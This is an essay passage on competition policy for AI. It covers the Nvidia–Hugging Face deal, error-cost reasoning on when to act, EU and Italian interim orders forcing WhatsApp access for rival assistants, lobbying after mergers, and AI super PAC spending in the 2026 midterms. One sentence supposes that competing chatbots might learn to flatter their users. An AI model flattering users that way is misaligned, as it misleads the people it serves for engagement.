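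Under the consumer-welfare standard, the department would have to show how the merger would harm chip buyers. Hugging Face maintains a widely used software library for running models and helps users send models to a cloud. If Nvidia made these tools work first or best on its own chips, some developers would stop considering AMD's, and weaker competition could eventually raise prices. The department would need evidence of how many chip purchases depend on Hugging Face. The number may be small, because the biggest buyers are labs and cloud companies that write their own software. Model weights are files, so developers can also post them on another site. The merger would remove little double markup, since most people use Hugging Face for free.

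The deal will probably be cleared, perhaps with a settlement that turns the pledge into a binding order. American judges have twice allowed large vertical mergers partly because of promises to rivals. AT&T's Time Warner business offered distributors arbitration, and Microsoft signed ten-year contracts to keep the game *Call of Duty* on competing services before it bought the game's maker. Nvidia, which was a party to one of those Microsoft contracts, would need to offer something similar, but so far it has only published a blog post.

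A neo-Brandeisian would probably block the deal because it would give the strongest chip maker ownership of a platform that all chip makers use. The evidence would be Nvidia's dominance, developers' dependence on the site and the conflict of interest, and no forecast of chip prices would be needed. In a letter to European competition authorities that Bologa quotes, ten civil-society groups similarly warned that Europe could replace dependence on AI models "with dependence at another" layer, chips. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), who favour an antimonopoly approach to AI, think rules set in advance are likely to work better than later lawsuits, so they might prefer a neutrality rule for whoever owns such a platform. That would help with a problem for the neo-Brandeisian position. Hugging Face's founder approached Nvidia about a sale, and if the government blocked it, the next bidder might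 be a cloud company with its own conflict of interest.

Teece's test for buying young rivals would also clear the deal at first sight. Hugging Face has a working product and a large following, but it does not threaten Nvidia's main source of revenue, because it increases demand for chips. A more careful dynamic analysis would consider that Hugging Face's software makes it easier to run the same model on chips from AMD, Google or Amazon, which makes developers less dependent on CUDA. Netscape's browser threatened Windows in much the same way, because programmers could write software for the browser that also worked on other operating systems. A court would want Hugging Face's engineering plans for rival chips and Nvidia's internal documents about them. If those documents showed that Nvidia wanted to slow that work, the dynamic case for blocking the deal would be stronger than the consumer-welfare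 case. Without such evidence, this school would most likely let the deal proceed and watch how quickly Hugging Face adds support for new chips.

The European Commission must first establish that it may review the Hugging Face purchase. It normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU, and Hugging Face falls well short. The Commission got around the same obstacle in 2024, when Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software divides work among chips. ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), a submission by a group of civil-society organizations, argued that the purchase would add another barrier protecting Nvidia's chips from competition. The Commission approved it without conditions, a decision the Open Markets Institute said it deeply regretted. Nvidia still challenged the Commission's right to review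 the Run:ai deal, and an EU court is due to rule on that in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may have no way to examine the Hugging Face purchase before it closes.

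## When should authorities act, and are they too slow or too aggressive?

Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the authorities and wait, so an enforcer knows when it must decide. It has to choose for itself when to bring a case about an exclusive contract, a default or a withdrawn API. If it acts too early, it may ban something useful, but if it waits, the excluded rivals may have closed by the time it wins. American courts worry mostly about banning useful conduct, partly because of the 1984 article "The Limits of Antitrust".

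### The error-cost argument

Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, began *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) from the premise that judges will often get antitrust cases wrong. He argued that wrongly excusing a monopolist does less lasting harm than wrongly condemning a useful practice. High prices attract entrants, so the damage from a monopoly shrinks over time, but a mistaken precedent binds every other firm and competition cannot correct it. He concluded that courts should lean towards leaving doubtful conduct alone.

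Easterbrook turned this into filters that a plaintiff would have to pass before a full trial. The plaintiff would have to show that the defendant had market power and could profit by harming consumers. A judge would then ask whether output had fallen and whether competing firms did business differently, which would give customers an alternative. Easterbrook was also suspicious of lawsuits by rivals, who lose from a competitor's efficiency as well as its abuses.

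Geoffrey Manne and Joshua Wright extended the argument in *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* (2010). They wrote that economists know little about new practices and tend to suspect monopoly, which makes false positives more likely. These errors also do more harm, because a new product can be worth far more to buyers than a slightly lower price on an old one.

Both points seem to apply strongly to AI, but both are also reasons to worry about too little enforcement. An enforcer that does not understand a new practice can miss its harm as easily as its benefit. And if innovation is so valuable, a court also makes a serious mistake when it wrongly lets a dominant firm exclude an innovative rival.

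### The threshold for acting

The argument is easier to test with numbers. Let p be the chance that the conduct is harmful, H the harm an order would prevent if it is, and B the benefit an order would destroy if it is not. On average, acting is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)B,

which is the same as

p > B/(B + H).

Suppose B is $10 billion and a monopoly would cost buyers $4 billion a year. If the monopoly would last three years, H is $12 billion, and an authority should act once the chance of harm exceeds 10/22, or about 45 percent. If it would last ten years, H is $40 billion and the threshold falls to 10/50, or 20 percent. Two officials who both put the chance of harm at 30 percent would therefore disagree about whether to sue if one expected the monopoly to last three years and the other ten.

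Much of the dispute about AI is over that forecast, and the evidence differs by layer. OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models nearly halved in two years, while Google's lead in search has lasted about two decades. Easterbrook's argument is therefore fairly strong for models and much weaker for phones, app stores and other ways of reaching users.

The formula also assumes that an order works at once. If the case takes five years, the order comes too late to prevent any of the harm from a three-year monopoly. It prevents only $20 billion of the harm from a ten-year monopoly, which raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.33. Slow courts therefore make bringing a case less worthwhile.

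### Waiting for information

An authority can also wait and learn more before deciding. In the ten-year monopoly example, with a 40 percent chance of harm, acting now is worth 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10, or $10 billion on average. If the authority would know for certain after a year whether the conduct was harmful, it could wait and act only if it was. In that case it would prevent $36 billion of harm instead of $40 billion. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 36, or $14.4 billion on average, so it is the better choice.

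But the market may tip during that year, and an order may then come too late to repair it. If the chance of this is t, waiting is worth $14.4 billion × (1 − t), so acting at once is better when t is above about 31 percent. Waiting is also a mistake if the authority learns nothing during the year, because its expected gain would then be $8.4 billion, less than if it had acted immediately.

A 31 percent chance that the market for models will tip within a year seems too high when four or five developers are near the frontier. An authority that watches a year of AI releases also learns a great deal about which leads last. Waiting is riskier when a start-up has lost its main route to customers, because the start-up may run out of money before the authority has learned anything.

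### Do markets correct themselves?

Jonathan Baker, a law professor at American University and a former chief economist of the FTC, accepts this reasoning but not the assumptions courts bring to it. In *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015), he argues that high prices do not reliably attract successful entrants, because a dominant firm may be using the disputed conduct to keep them out. Cartels show that market power can last. A 2006 research review by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within one. In the example above, a five-year monopoly gives a threshold of 0.33.

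Baker also objects that courts count the good conduct a strict rule might discourage but give too little weight to the bad conduct it deters. A lawsuit that ends too late to save a rival may still stop another firm from copying the defendant. The Supreme Court's stated worries have been about excessive enforcement. In *Matsushita* (1986), it described predatory pricing schemes as "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful", and in *Trinko* it gave the harm from false positives as a reason not to extend liability for monopolists.

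Courts can overturn bad precedents. In 1977 the Supreme Court overturned a ten-year-old rule against manufacturers assigning sales territories to dealers. But its 1911 ban on minimum resale prices lasted until 2007, so Easterbrook was right that a mistaken rule can outlast most monopolies.

Defenders of the error-cost approach have two good replies. First, a private plaintiff in the United States can collect three times its losses, which makes firms avoid even lawful conduct that a jury might misunderstand. Second, evidence that markets correct themselves slowly does not prove that courts are faster.

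The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group that Manne founded, replies in *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* that the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea that large technology companies can simply extend their dominance into AI. Several predicted barriers to entry turned out lower than expected, and a user gains little from other people using the same model. This is evidence against rapid tipping. But both start-ups grew on money and computing from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, so their growth is better evidence that firms can enter with an incumbent's help than that they can enter without it.

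Baker has the stronger argument about what judges should assume. Judges should ask how long a particular monopoly is likely to last rather than rely on a general belief that monopolies fade, although the answer will often favour the defendant in a case about AI models.

### How long cases take

Four well-known cases took between four and a half and nearly seven years to reach a remedy or judgment. AI would change a great deal in that time. The last column shows how far the cost of a given level of AI capability would fall during each case if it halved every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates.

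| Case | Start | Remedy or judgment | Length | Fall in AI cost over the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Microsoft* | Complaint, May 1998 | Final remedy, November 2002 | 4 years 6 months | About 100-fold |
| *United States v. Google* (search) | Complaint, October 2020 | Remedies ruling, September 2025 | 4 years 10 months | About 160-fold |
| *FTC v. Meta* | Complaint, December 2020 | Judgment for Meta, November 2025 | 4 years 11 months | About 170-fold |
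| Google Shopping (EU) | Formal investigation, November 2010 | Decision and fine, June 2017 | 6 years 7 months | About 900-fold |

These figures exclude appeals, which lasted until 2024 in Google Shopping, and the months or years of investigation before the American complaints. During the search case, OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

Some of the delay harmed identifiable companies. Google's default contracts stayed in force throughout the search case. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google advertising executive, closed its consumer service in May 2023. The trial did not open until 12 September, according to American Economic Liberties Project's *The Google Search Trial* (2023). In the shopping case, the Commission found that some comparison sites had suddenly lost more than 80 percent of their traffic from Google. By the time Microsoft's final remedy took effect, Netscape belonged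 to AOL and had lost most of its users.

According to an essay in ProMarket, Google's AI business is another harmful result of delay, because Google built it with profits, computing equipment and data from its search monopoly. That is probably true, but the same profits paid for the research behind the transformer, which Google published and its rivals used. An earlier remedy might have weakened Google in AI and also delayed the technology that now threatens the company.

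Early action could also have backfired. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the idea four months later, after Anthropic told the court that losing Google's support would help OpenAI and Microsoft. A forced sale meant to stop Google from dominating AI might have weakened one of Google's strongest competitors.

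The department still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. Judge Mehta refused to order the sale, which the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, attributes mainly to the changes generative AI was bringing. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* highlights his call for "humility" in a changing market and treats the timing as proof of antitrust's limits. AEI argues that the department should have warned Google about its long default contracts and let the companies adjust. A warning would have been quicker than a five-year lawsuit, but Google was paying billions of dollars a year for those contracts and had little reason to give them up.

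Mehta may also have overestimated the new competition. A second essay in ProMarket argues that Google can still pay to be the default search engine and now shows AI answers in its results, so it will keep collecting most of the data needed to improve answers. If so, the arrival of chatbots was a reason to change the remedy, but not necessarily to weaken it.

In the other cases, authorities seem to have been both too slow and too aggressive. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft's break-up, and the appeals court threw the order out a year later. The FTC may have erred in 2012, when it let Facebook buy Instagram after a review of a few months. By the time its lawsuit against Meta reached judgment, TikTok had changed the market. But a break-up in 2021 would have split Meta just as TikTok was becoming a serious rival. The FTC also closed an inquiry into Google's search results in 2013 because it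 concluded that the disputed changes mostly helped users, and acting faster would not have settled the disagreement over whether they did.

### What officials and scholars propose for AI

Melissa Holyoak, then a Republican FTC commissioner, wanted enforcers to watch closely without making rules in advance. *Antitrust and AI* (Holyoak, 2025) described competition among developers as intense but pointed to high fixed costs and network effects as signs of later consolidation. She was particularly concerned about a strategy Carl Shapiro had called "open early, closed late", in which a developer offers generous access so that other companies build products on its model, then restricts access or raises fees once it dominates.

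Holyoak's warning helps enforcers decide what evidence to collect now, such as promises made to app developers. But she did not say how much dependence, or how large a fee increase, would justify a lawsuit. She also based her expectation of consolidation partly on investors tiring of companies that made no profit from models. That pressure has eased at least at Anthropic, which had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

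ICLE agrees that authorities can act too late as well as too early. It worries more about rules such as the Digital Markets Act, which require legislators to predict how technology will develop. That law may cover an AI feature inside a large platform but not a stand-alone assistant, however successful the assistant becomes. ICLE considers existing antitrust law flexible enough to deal with exclusionary conduct, and wants authorities to examine whether rivals can make up for a platform's advantage through other distribution channels or a better product. This approach is sensible, but it leaves the slow procedure in place.

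Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, drew the opposite lesson from the Google remedy. In *Google Decision Demonstrates Need to Overhaul Competition Policy for AI Era* (2025), they argue that policies designed for a "relatively static industrial age" are inadequate for AI, and that Congress should quickly define how AI competition will work. Legislation could spare enforcers from proving the same points in every case, but Congress has rarely legislated on technology quickly, and a law could go out of date before the first case.

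Fiona Scott Morton favours acting while the market is still open. In 2019 she chaired a University of Chicago committee on digital platforms that considered false negatives especially harmful in markets that tip, because later entry may not undo the damage. Her work with Athey on AI gives another reason to act early, because a supplier's power over its customers can grow while its prices are still low. Both arguments increase H in the threshold.

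Athey, who spoke at the Stanford conference SIEPR reported on, thought rules giving AI start-ups fair access to phones were coming too slowly. An essay in Time warned that years of further entrenchment could "permanently hamper" AI start-ups, and suggested regulating cloud platforms like utilities. The case for acting early is more convincing for access to phones and cloud platforms than for the market in models, where leads have been short.

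### Italy's order on WhatsApp

European authorities can act faster by issuing interim measures, which are temporary orders made before they decide whether a firm broke the law. They used such measures against Meta in 2025 and 2026.

WhatsApp has an API that businesses can use to exchange messages with customers. OpenAI, Perplexity and smaller companies such as Luzia had used it to offer their AI assistants. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms that banned general-purpose assistants, with full effect from 15 January 2026. A shop could still have a bot answer questions about orders, but Meta AI would be the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

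This closely resembles the pattern Holyoak described four months earlier, except that Meta won its position in messaging before AI assistants arrived. According to ICLE, Meta explained that WhatsApp's business service exists so companies can talk to their customers, and that supporting general chatbots would take substantial resources.

Italy's competition authority opened a case in July 2025 over the way Meta built its own assistant into WhatsApp. On 25 November it widened the case to cover the new terms and began a procedure for interim measures, giving Meta seven days to reply, according to PPC Land. On 22 December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business solution terms*. The order came 27 days after the procedure began and before the ban took full effect.

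The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) sets out a two-part test for interim measures. The conduct must appear to be an abuse of dominance, and it must threaten serious and irreparable harm to competition while the investigation continues. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* explains that the authority pointed, for the second part, to Meta's exclusive access to an enormous number of users and to "unrepeatable" opportunities to train models. If Goldstein and Salib are right that user data now matter little, the training argument is the weaker of the two, because access to so many users would matter even if Meta learned nothing from them.

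### The European Commission's order

The Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 and told Meta in February that it might impose interim measures. On 4 March 2026 Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee, and in May it also offered a month of free access (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the earlier free terms within five working days. The day before, Italy's authority had announced that it was closing its case because the Commission had extended the European investigation to Italy in April (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Meta*).

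The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives the legal test for interim measures, from Article 8 of a 2003 regulation. The Commission must find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. It concluded that Meta had probably dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, and had refused other companies access to infrastructure that it had developed for them and previously let them use. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

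The test closely matches the calculation of whether to wait. "Irreparable" harm is harm that a later order cannot undo, which is what t measures. The Commission can also accept weaker proof at this stage because a temporary order does less damage if it is mistaken. Suppose a mistaken order costs $3 billion ($1 billion a year for three years) instead of $10 billion. If the monopoly it prevents would cost $40 billion, the order is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 3/43, or about 7 percent.

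Ribera, the EU's competition chief, stressed that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Restoring the old terms also spared the Commission from having to calculate a price, but in effect it set the price at zero. Meta complained that some of the world's largest companies would now get "the paid-for WhatsApp Business product for free", at the expense of the European firms that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission could perhaps have reduced this cost by making the rival assistants' providers set money aside for Meta to collect if it won the case.

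The evidence of irreparable harm seems stronger for small providers than for large ones. ICLE distinguishes small providers such as Luzia, Poke and Zapia, which lack their own distribution, from ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which can reach users in other ways. A small assistant that lost WhatsApp for three years might well close. OpenAI would survive, and if the market for assistants is tipping towards anyone, OpenAI is at least as likely to win as Meta. The order could therefore strengthen OpenAI, the market leader, while it protects the small firms. Ribera did not separate the two groups, and noted that half of the complainants were American.

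Meta appealed the Commission's interim order to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The appeal does not automatically suspend the order. Unless the court intervenes, the order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or until June 2029, whichever comes first. In the full decision, which MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarizes, the Commission rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified the ban.

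The last disputed point is how much rivals must need access. The law firm Steptoe expects the main case to depend on whether access is indispensable or just attractive, but notes that an authority can prove abuse more easily when a firm withdraws access it previously gave. The *Android Auto* judgment suggests that the Commission may not have to prove indispensability, because Meta built the API for outside businesses. Meta can answer that it built the API for shops and airlines, not for competing assistants.

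Meta can take some hope from an earlier case. The Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health in 2001, but the court suspended them within months and the Commission later withdrew them. The Commission did not impose interim measures again until 2019, when it ordered the chip maker Broadcom to drop exclusivity terms from its contracts. Steptoe reads the Broadcom decision as extending the power to harm that builds up gradually, which would suit a case about AI assistants. Ribera said the Commission would use the power again in similar circumstances.

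### How much faster is this?

The Commission acted about six months after it opened its investigation, compared with nearly seven years in Google Shopping. But that was still almost five months after the ban took effect, longer than the recent three-month lag between the best closed and open models. Italy's 27 days came much closer to the pace of the market. The Digital Markets Act already covers WhatsApp, but it did not help. Interim measures under the Act require an apparent breach of one of its listed duties, and Steptoe finds that none of them fits, since the duty to open WhatsApp applies to rival messaging services. This is a warning for Wheeler and Baer's approach, because the general prohibition on abusing dominance covered a problem that a law from 2022 did not.

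American enforcers can seek a preliminary injunction, but they usually have to persuade a judge that they will probably win the case. In December 1997 a judge ordered Microsoft to stop requiring computer makers to take its browser with Windows while a dispute over an earlier settlement continued. The appeals court overturned the order six months later.

In a case like the one against Meta, the legal test would be a harder problem than speed. Meta ended an arrangement it had entered voluntarily, as the ski company did in *Aspen Skiing*. But the assistants' access had been free, so Meta gave up little or no revenue by ending it, and a court might find no sacrifice of profit. Under *Trinko*, the assistant makers could therefore lose even if a faster procedure decided the case in months instead of years.

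## Is the political power of AI firms a matter for antitrust?

Congress could override *Trinko* or give American agencies a faster procedure, but the companies this would restrain can lobby against it. Neo-Brandeisians count such influence among the harms of concentration. Other schools mostly leave it to election law, because a firm can have political influence without overcharging anyone.

### From profits to influence and back

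The argument has three steps. Firms that dominate a market earn higher profits than they would under competition. They spend some of those profits on influencing government. They then use that influence to protect their profits, by winning laws that keep rivals out or blocking laws that would let them in.

The idea that antitrust should limit the political power of firms is as old as American antitrust law. American Affairs quotes Senator John Sherman's argument that a country unwilling to "endure a king as a political power" should not accept one over the necessaries of life. In *Other People's Money* (1914), Brandeis attacked a small group of bankers who controlled much of American industry, and called bigness a curse. Khan wrote in 2017 that Congress had passed the antitrust laws for "a host of political economic ends", including people's interests as workers and citizens. Wu added in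 *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that a few firms can agree on a political aim and share its cost more easily than hundreds can.

Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, wrote the best-known scholarly defence, "The Political Content of Antitrust" (1979). He called it "bad history, bad policy, and bad law" to exclude political values from antitrust. He feared that concentrated wealth would breed antidemocratic pressure, that a few private decisions would control everyone's welfare, and that the government would have to grow to keep giant firms in check. But Pitofsky wanted economic analysis to still come first and did not want the law to protect small businesses from competition, so his position is narrower than that of many who cite him.

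Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, formalize the argument in a model of firms that compete and lobby. Suppose two firms face buyers who want 40 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $10 to supply. In the Cournot model, each firm earns $100. If a law that handicaps outside competitors raises what buyers will pay by $3 a unit, each firm's profit rises to $121, a combined gain of $42. If the two firms merged, the law would raise their profit from $225 to $272, a gain of about $47. The gain is smaller without a merger because competition between the two firms passes part of the law's benefit on to buyers. A merged firm also has no rival that can benefit from the law without paying for the lobbying.

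### Lobbying after mergers

Cowgill and colleagues tested this prediction on companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1999 and 2017. They counted merging companies as one both before and after the deal, so that adding two lobbying budgets would not look like an increase.

They first tracked each unit's political spending over time, controlling for slow-changing characteristics that might lead companies both to merge and to lobby. In a separate analysis, they used merger waves, periods when deals surge across the economy. A wave affects some companies more than others because of their initial characteristics, and a single company's political plans are unlikely to have caused it.

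By either method, lobbying rose after mergers and stayed higher. After the average merger, companies spent an extra $70,000 to $180,000 on lobbying every half-year, or about 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms typically spent. Merging also raised the chance that a company would set up its first in-house lobbying operation by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Only 8 percent of companies had lobbied at all at the start of the period. Lobbying rose more when the merging companies were big or in the same industry. Companies' campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and that increase was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

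If companies had been lobbying to get their mergers approved, their spending should have risen before the deals, but the study found little sign of this. It also found no evidence that companies faced more political risk after merging, which might have led them to lobby defensively.

This is good evidence for the second step of the argument, but it does not show that the extra lobbying worked. Cowgill and colleagues also discuss a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani, who found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. Both results can be true, since a merger is a sudden change and industries differ in many other ways. Applying either to AI takes some caution, because frontier labs have grown mainly by raising money and winning customers, not by merging.

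### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first large test of AI money in politics. Much of it went through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million. Of that, the industry side spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour stricter safety rules or oppose AI companies on populist grounds spent $44.4 million.

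Leading the Future was the main network on the industry side. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The network wants one federal law to replace state AI rules. Its backers say the state rules would entrench the largest firms. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the network also aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed such rules.

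Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI bill and was running for Congress. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future and its main opponent, Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, who lost in June. By late October, only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested races in the general election.

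The AI industry did poorly in the November elections. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that its groups had done badly while safety groups "won big". Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it had entered, in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported also lost. Gage counts 41 local votes on data centres, of which the industry lost 40.

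A larger set of figures gives the same impression but is weaker evidence about AI, because most of the money came from crypto. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. Of the $250 million that the two industries' groups spent, about $170 million came from crypto.

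These results do not show that money has no influence. Democrats won an unusually large national victory, so some of the Republicans the industry backed would probably have lost no matter who funded their advertising, and Hashim thinks that AI itself decided few votes outside local contests. The industry also got the result it wanted in the Bores primary. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A group that lawmakers fear can change votes in Congress without spending anything, and election results would not show that influence. The defeats should make lawmakers less afraid, as Hashim expects, but the best evidence will be what the next Congress does about AI.

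The source of the money does not fit the first step of the argument well. OpenAI was losing money, and much of Leading the Future's funding came from individuals whose wealth depended on venture capital and shares. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) allow for this in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, because they expect a concentrated industry to make a few people very rich and therefore politically influential, but investors can also become rich from a competitive industry.

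AI companies also did not all want the same thing. In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Bond and McDaniel (2026) trace the spending to political divisions within the industry. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First's side, which opposed a network that OpenAI's president helped fund. Brandeis would probably have welcomed the split, since each side could challenge the other's claims. An AI monopolist would have had no such opponent in its own industry.

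### What people read and what governments buy

AI companies could also gain political power by shaping what people learn. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that if most applications depend on a few models, those models' developers will influence which subjects people discuss. A company may promote profitable information, or its owner may promote personal views. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users could compare Grok's answers with those of other chatbots, which would have been harder if one company had supplied them all.

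But more competition would not prevent every kind of manipulation. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that competition can increase the harm when companies profit from surveillance and manipulation. Ten chatbots competing for attention might all learn to flatter their users. Antitrust can keep one owner from controlling the answers most people see, but privacy and consumer-protection laws are better suited to stopping a harmful practice that every competitor has reason to copy.

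European law treats a merger's effect on public debate separately from its effect on competition. The EU's merger regulation lets a member state intervene to protect media plurality even when the Commission has no objection on competition grounds. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 also requires national authorities to assess whether certain media mergers threaten pluralism or editorial independence. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for publishers, broadcasters and online platforms, so it is unclear how well they would cover a merger between two AI labs. But they offer a way to consider political harm without asking a competition authority to express it as an effect on prices.

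Governments that buy AI can become dependent on the companies that sell it. Narechania and Sitaraman expect suppliers in a concentrated market to charge public agencies more and offer them worse service. A police force that relies on a biased facial-recognition system may have no other supplier to turn to if the company has driven out its rivals. An agency may also hesitate to penalize a company whose software it needs every day.

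This dependence does not require a monopoly. A tax office that spends three years building its systems around one model may find it hard to leave, even if four companies sell good models. Better purchasing would often help more than an antitrust case. The office could buy from two suppliers, keep control of its data and test every year whether it could switch. Draft guidance from the White House budget office in 2023 told agencies to avoid lock-in and promote competition in what they buy.

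### Rules for a whole industry

Narechania and Sitaraman think lawsuits will not be enough and would also use the law that governs networks, platforms and utilities. The Open Markets Institute also wants to apply lessons from railways, telecommunications and utilities to AI. The main proposals all have precedents in older industries or current public projects.

| Tool | Precedent | Use in AI | Main difficulty |
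|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of layers | A 1906 law stopped railways from carrying goods of companies they partly owned | Cloud companies could not also own models or applications | It gives up the savings from integration |
| Non-discrimination | Carriers published their prices and charged every customer the same | Clouds and labs would serve all developers on equal terms | An integrated firm can favour itself in ways that are hard to see |
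| Rate regulation | Regulators set prices for utilities | An agency would cap the price of access | The product changes within months |
| Interoperability, to ease entry | Customers could keep their phone number when they changed company | A common API would let software switch between models | A standard may lag behind new features |
| Public option | Japan has planned a public supercomputer for AI companies | A public cloud would compete with private ones | It needs scarce chips and engineers |

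A monopolization case deals with one firm's past conduct, whereas a separation rule would cover every company at a given layer before any of them did harm. To enforce the rule, an agency would only have to show that a company owned two businesses the rule keeps apart. The agency could also revise the rule as the technology changed, without waiting for a suitable case to reach the Supreme Court. Narechania and Sitaraman add that private lawsuits are a poor substitute because a start-up may be afraid to sue the company that supplies its cloud or model.

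The Supreme Court's decision in *linkLine* (2009) shows what such rules could change. AT&T sold wholesale internet lines to rivals at high prices while selling its own retail service cheaply, so the rivals had little room to make a profit. The Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them and therefore no duty to offer a price that let them compete. By the same reasoning, a lab could charge the maker of a rival coding tool $25 a month for the tokens an average user needs, and sell its own tool for $20 a month. Unless the $20 price was predatory, the rival would probably lose in court.

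An equal-price rule would help less than it seems. The lab could charge the division that makes its own tool $25 as well and still sell the tool for $20, because the money would only move between its divisions. A separate owner would lose at least $5 a month on every user at that price and would soon have to raise it. This helps explain why Narechania and Sitaraman consider separation easier to enforce than non-discrimination.

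They also take a political reason for acting early from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Lawmakers know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, the industry has become powerful enough to stop them. The results of the 2026 midterms suggest that AI companies are not yet that powerful, at least in the United States.

Goldstein and Salib object that the proposals conflict. As they understand it, utility regulation accepts a single dominant firm and controls its price and quality, while a public option tries to give that firm a competitor. They also doubt that a public lab could keep up with private ones, given that Meta has reportedly offered top engineers $100 million. Public money might mostly replace private investment, they argue, unless the lab pursued a goal that companies would neglect. They reject cooperatives,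 which would return profits to users, because frontier labs are spending whatever they earn on research. They think taxes and ordinary regulation are better ways to spread AI's benefits and control its risks.

Their objection is convincing against price caps on frontier models, which a regulator would have to revise every few months. It is weaker against Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal for the cloud, because Goldstein and Salib analyze only models and accept that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. Separation would still have drawbacks there. Narechania and Sitaraman would let a company combine chips and cloud computing for now, but Google would have to give up either its cloud or its AI lab. Google's lab gives its chip designers a large customer and early knowledge of what new models need, and those chips are among the strongest competition Nvidia has.

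### Can a court weigh political harm?

Suppose a merger between two AI companies would save their customers $50 million a year and increase their lobbying by $360,000. A judge could check the savings against company documents, but nobody knows how much influence the lobbying would buy or what that influence would be worth in dollars. In an essay for CPI, one critic asks neo-Brandeisians what principle should settle such trade-offs between consumers and other interests. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power* concludes that the findings of Cowgill and colleagues are not robust enough for enforcers to quantify the link. In a VoxEU column, these economists suggest that merger guidelines could take lobbying power into account. Judges would still need a way to weigh that power against savings to consumers.

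Neo-Brandeisians have a good reply in Pitofsky's approach, which lets political concerns influence general rules but keeps them out of individual cases. In 1979, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a ban on mergers between companies that each had at least $2 billion in sales or assets. A judge could have applied it by checking the two companies' financial statements. Congress never passed the bill, and any such limit is somewhat arbitrary, but elected lawmakers are entitled to choose one. However, a merger limit would do little about the frontier labs, because they can become enormous without acquiring other companies.

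Antitrust enforcers can act against the market power behind an AI firm's lobbying, but usually not against the lobbying itself. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the railways' publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers, even though the railways wanted to damage a competitor. An AI lab that lobbied for a law to exclude open-weight models would have the same protection, unless its campaign was a sham.

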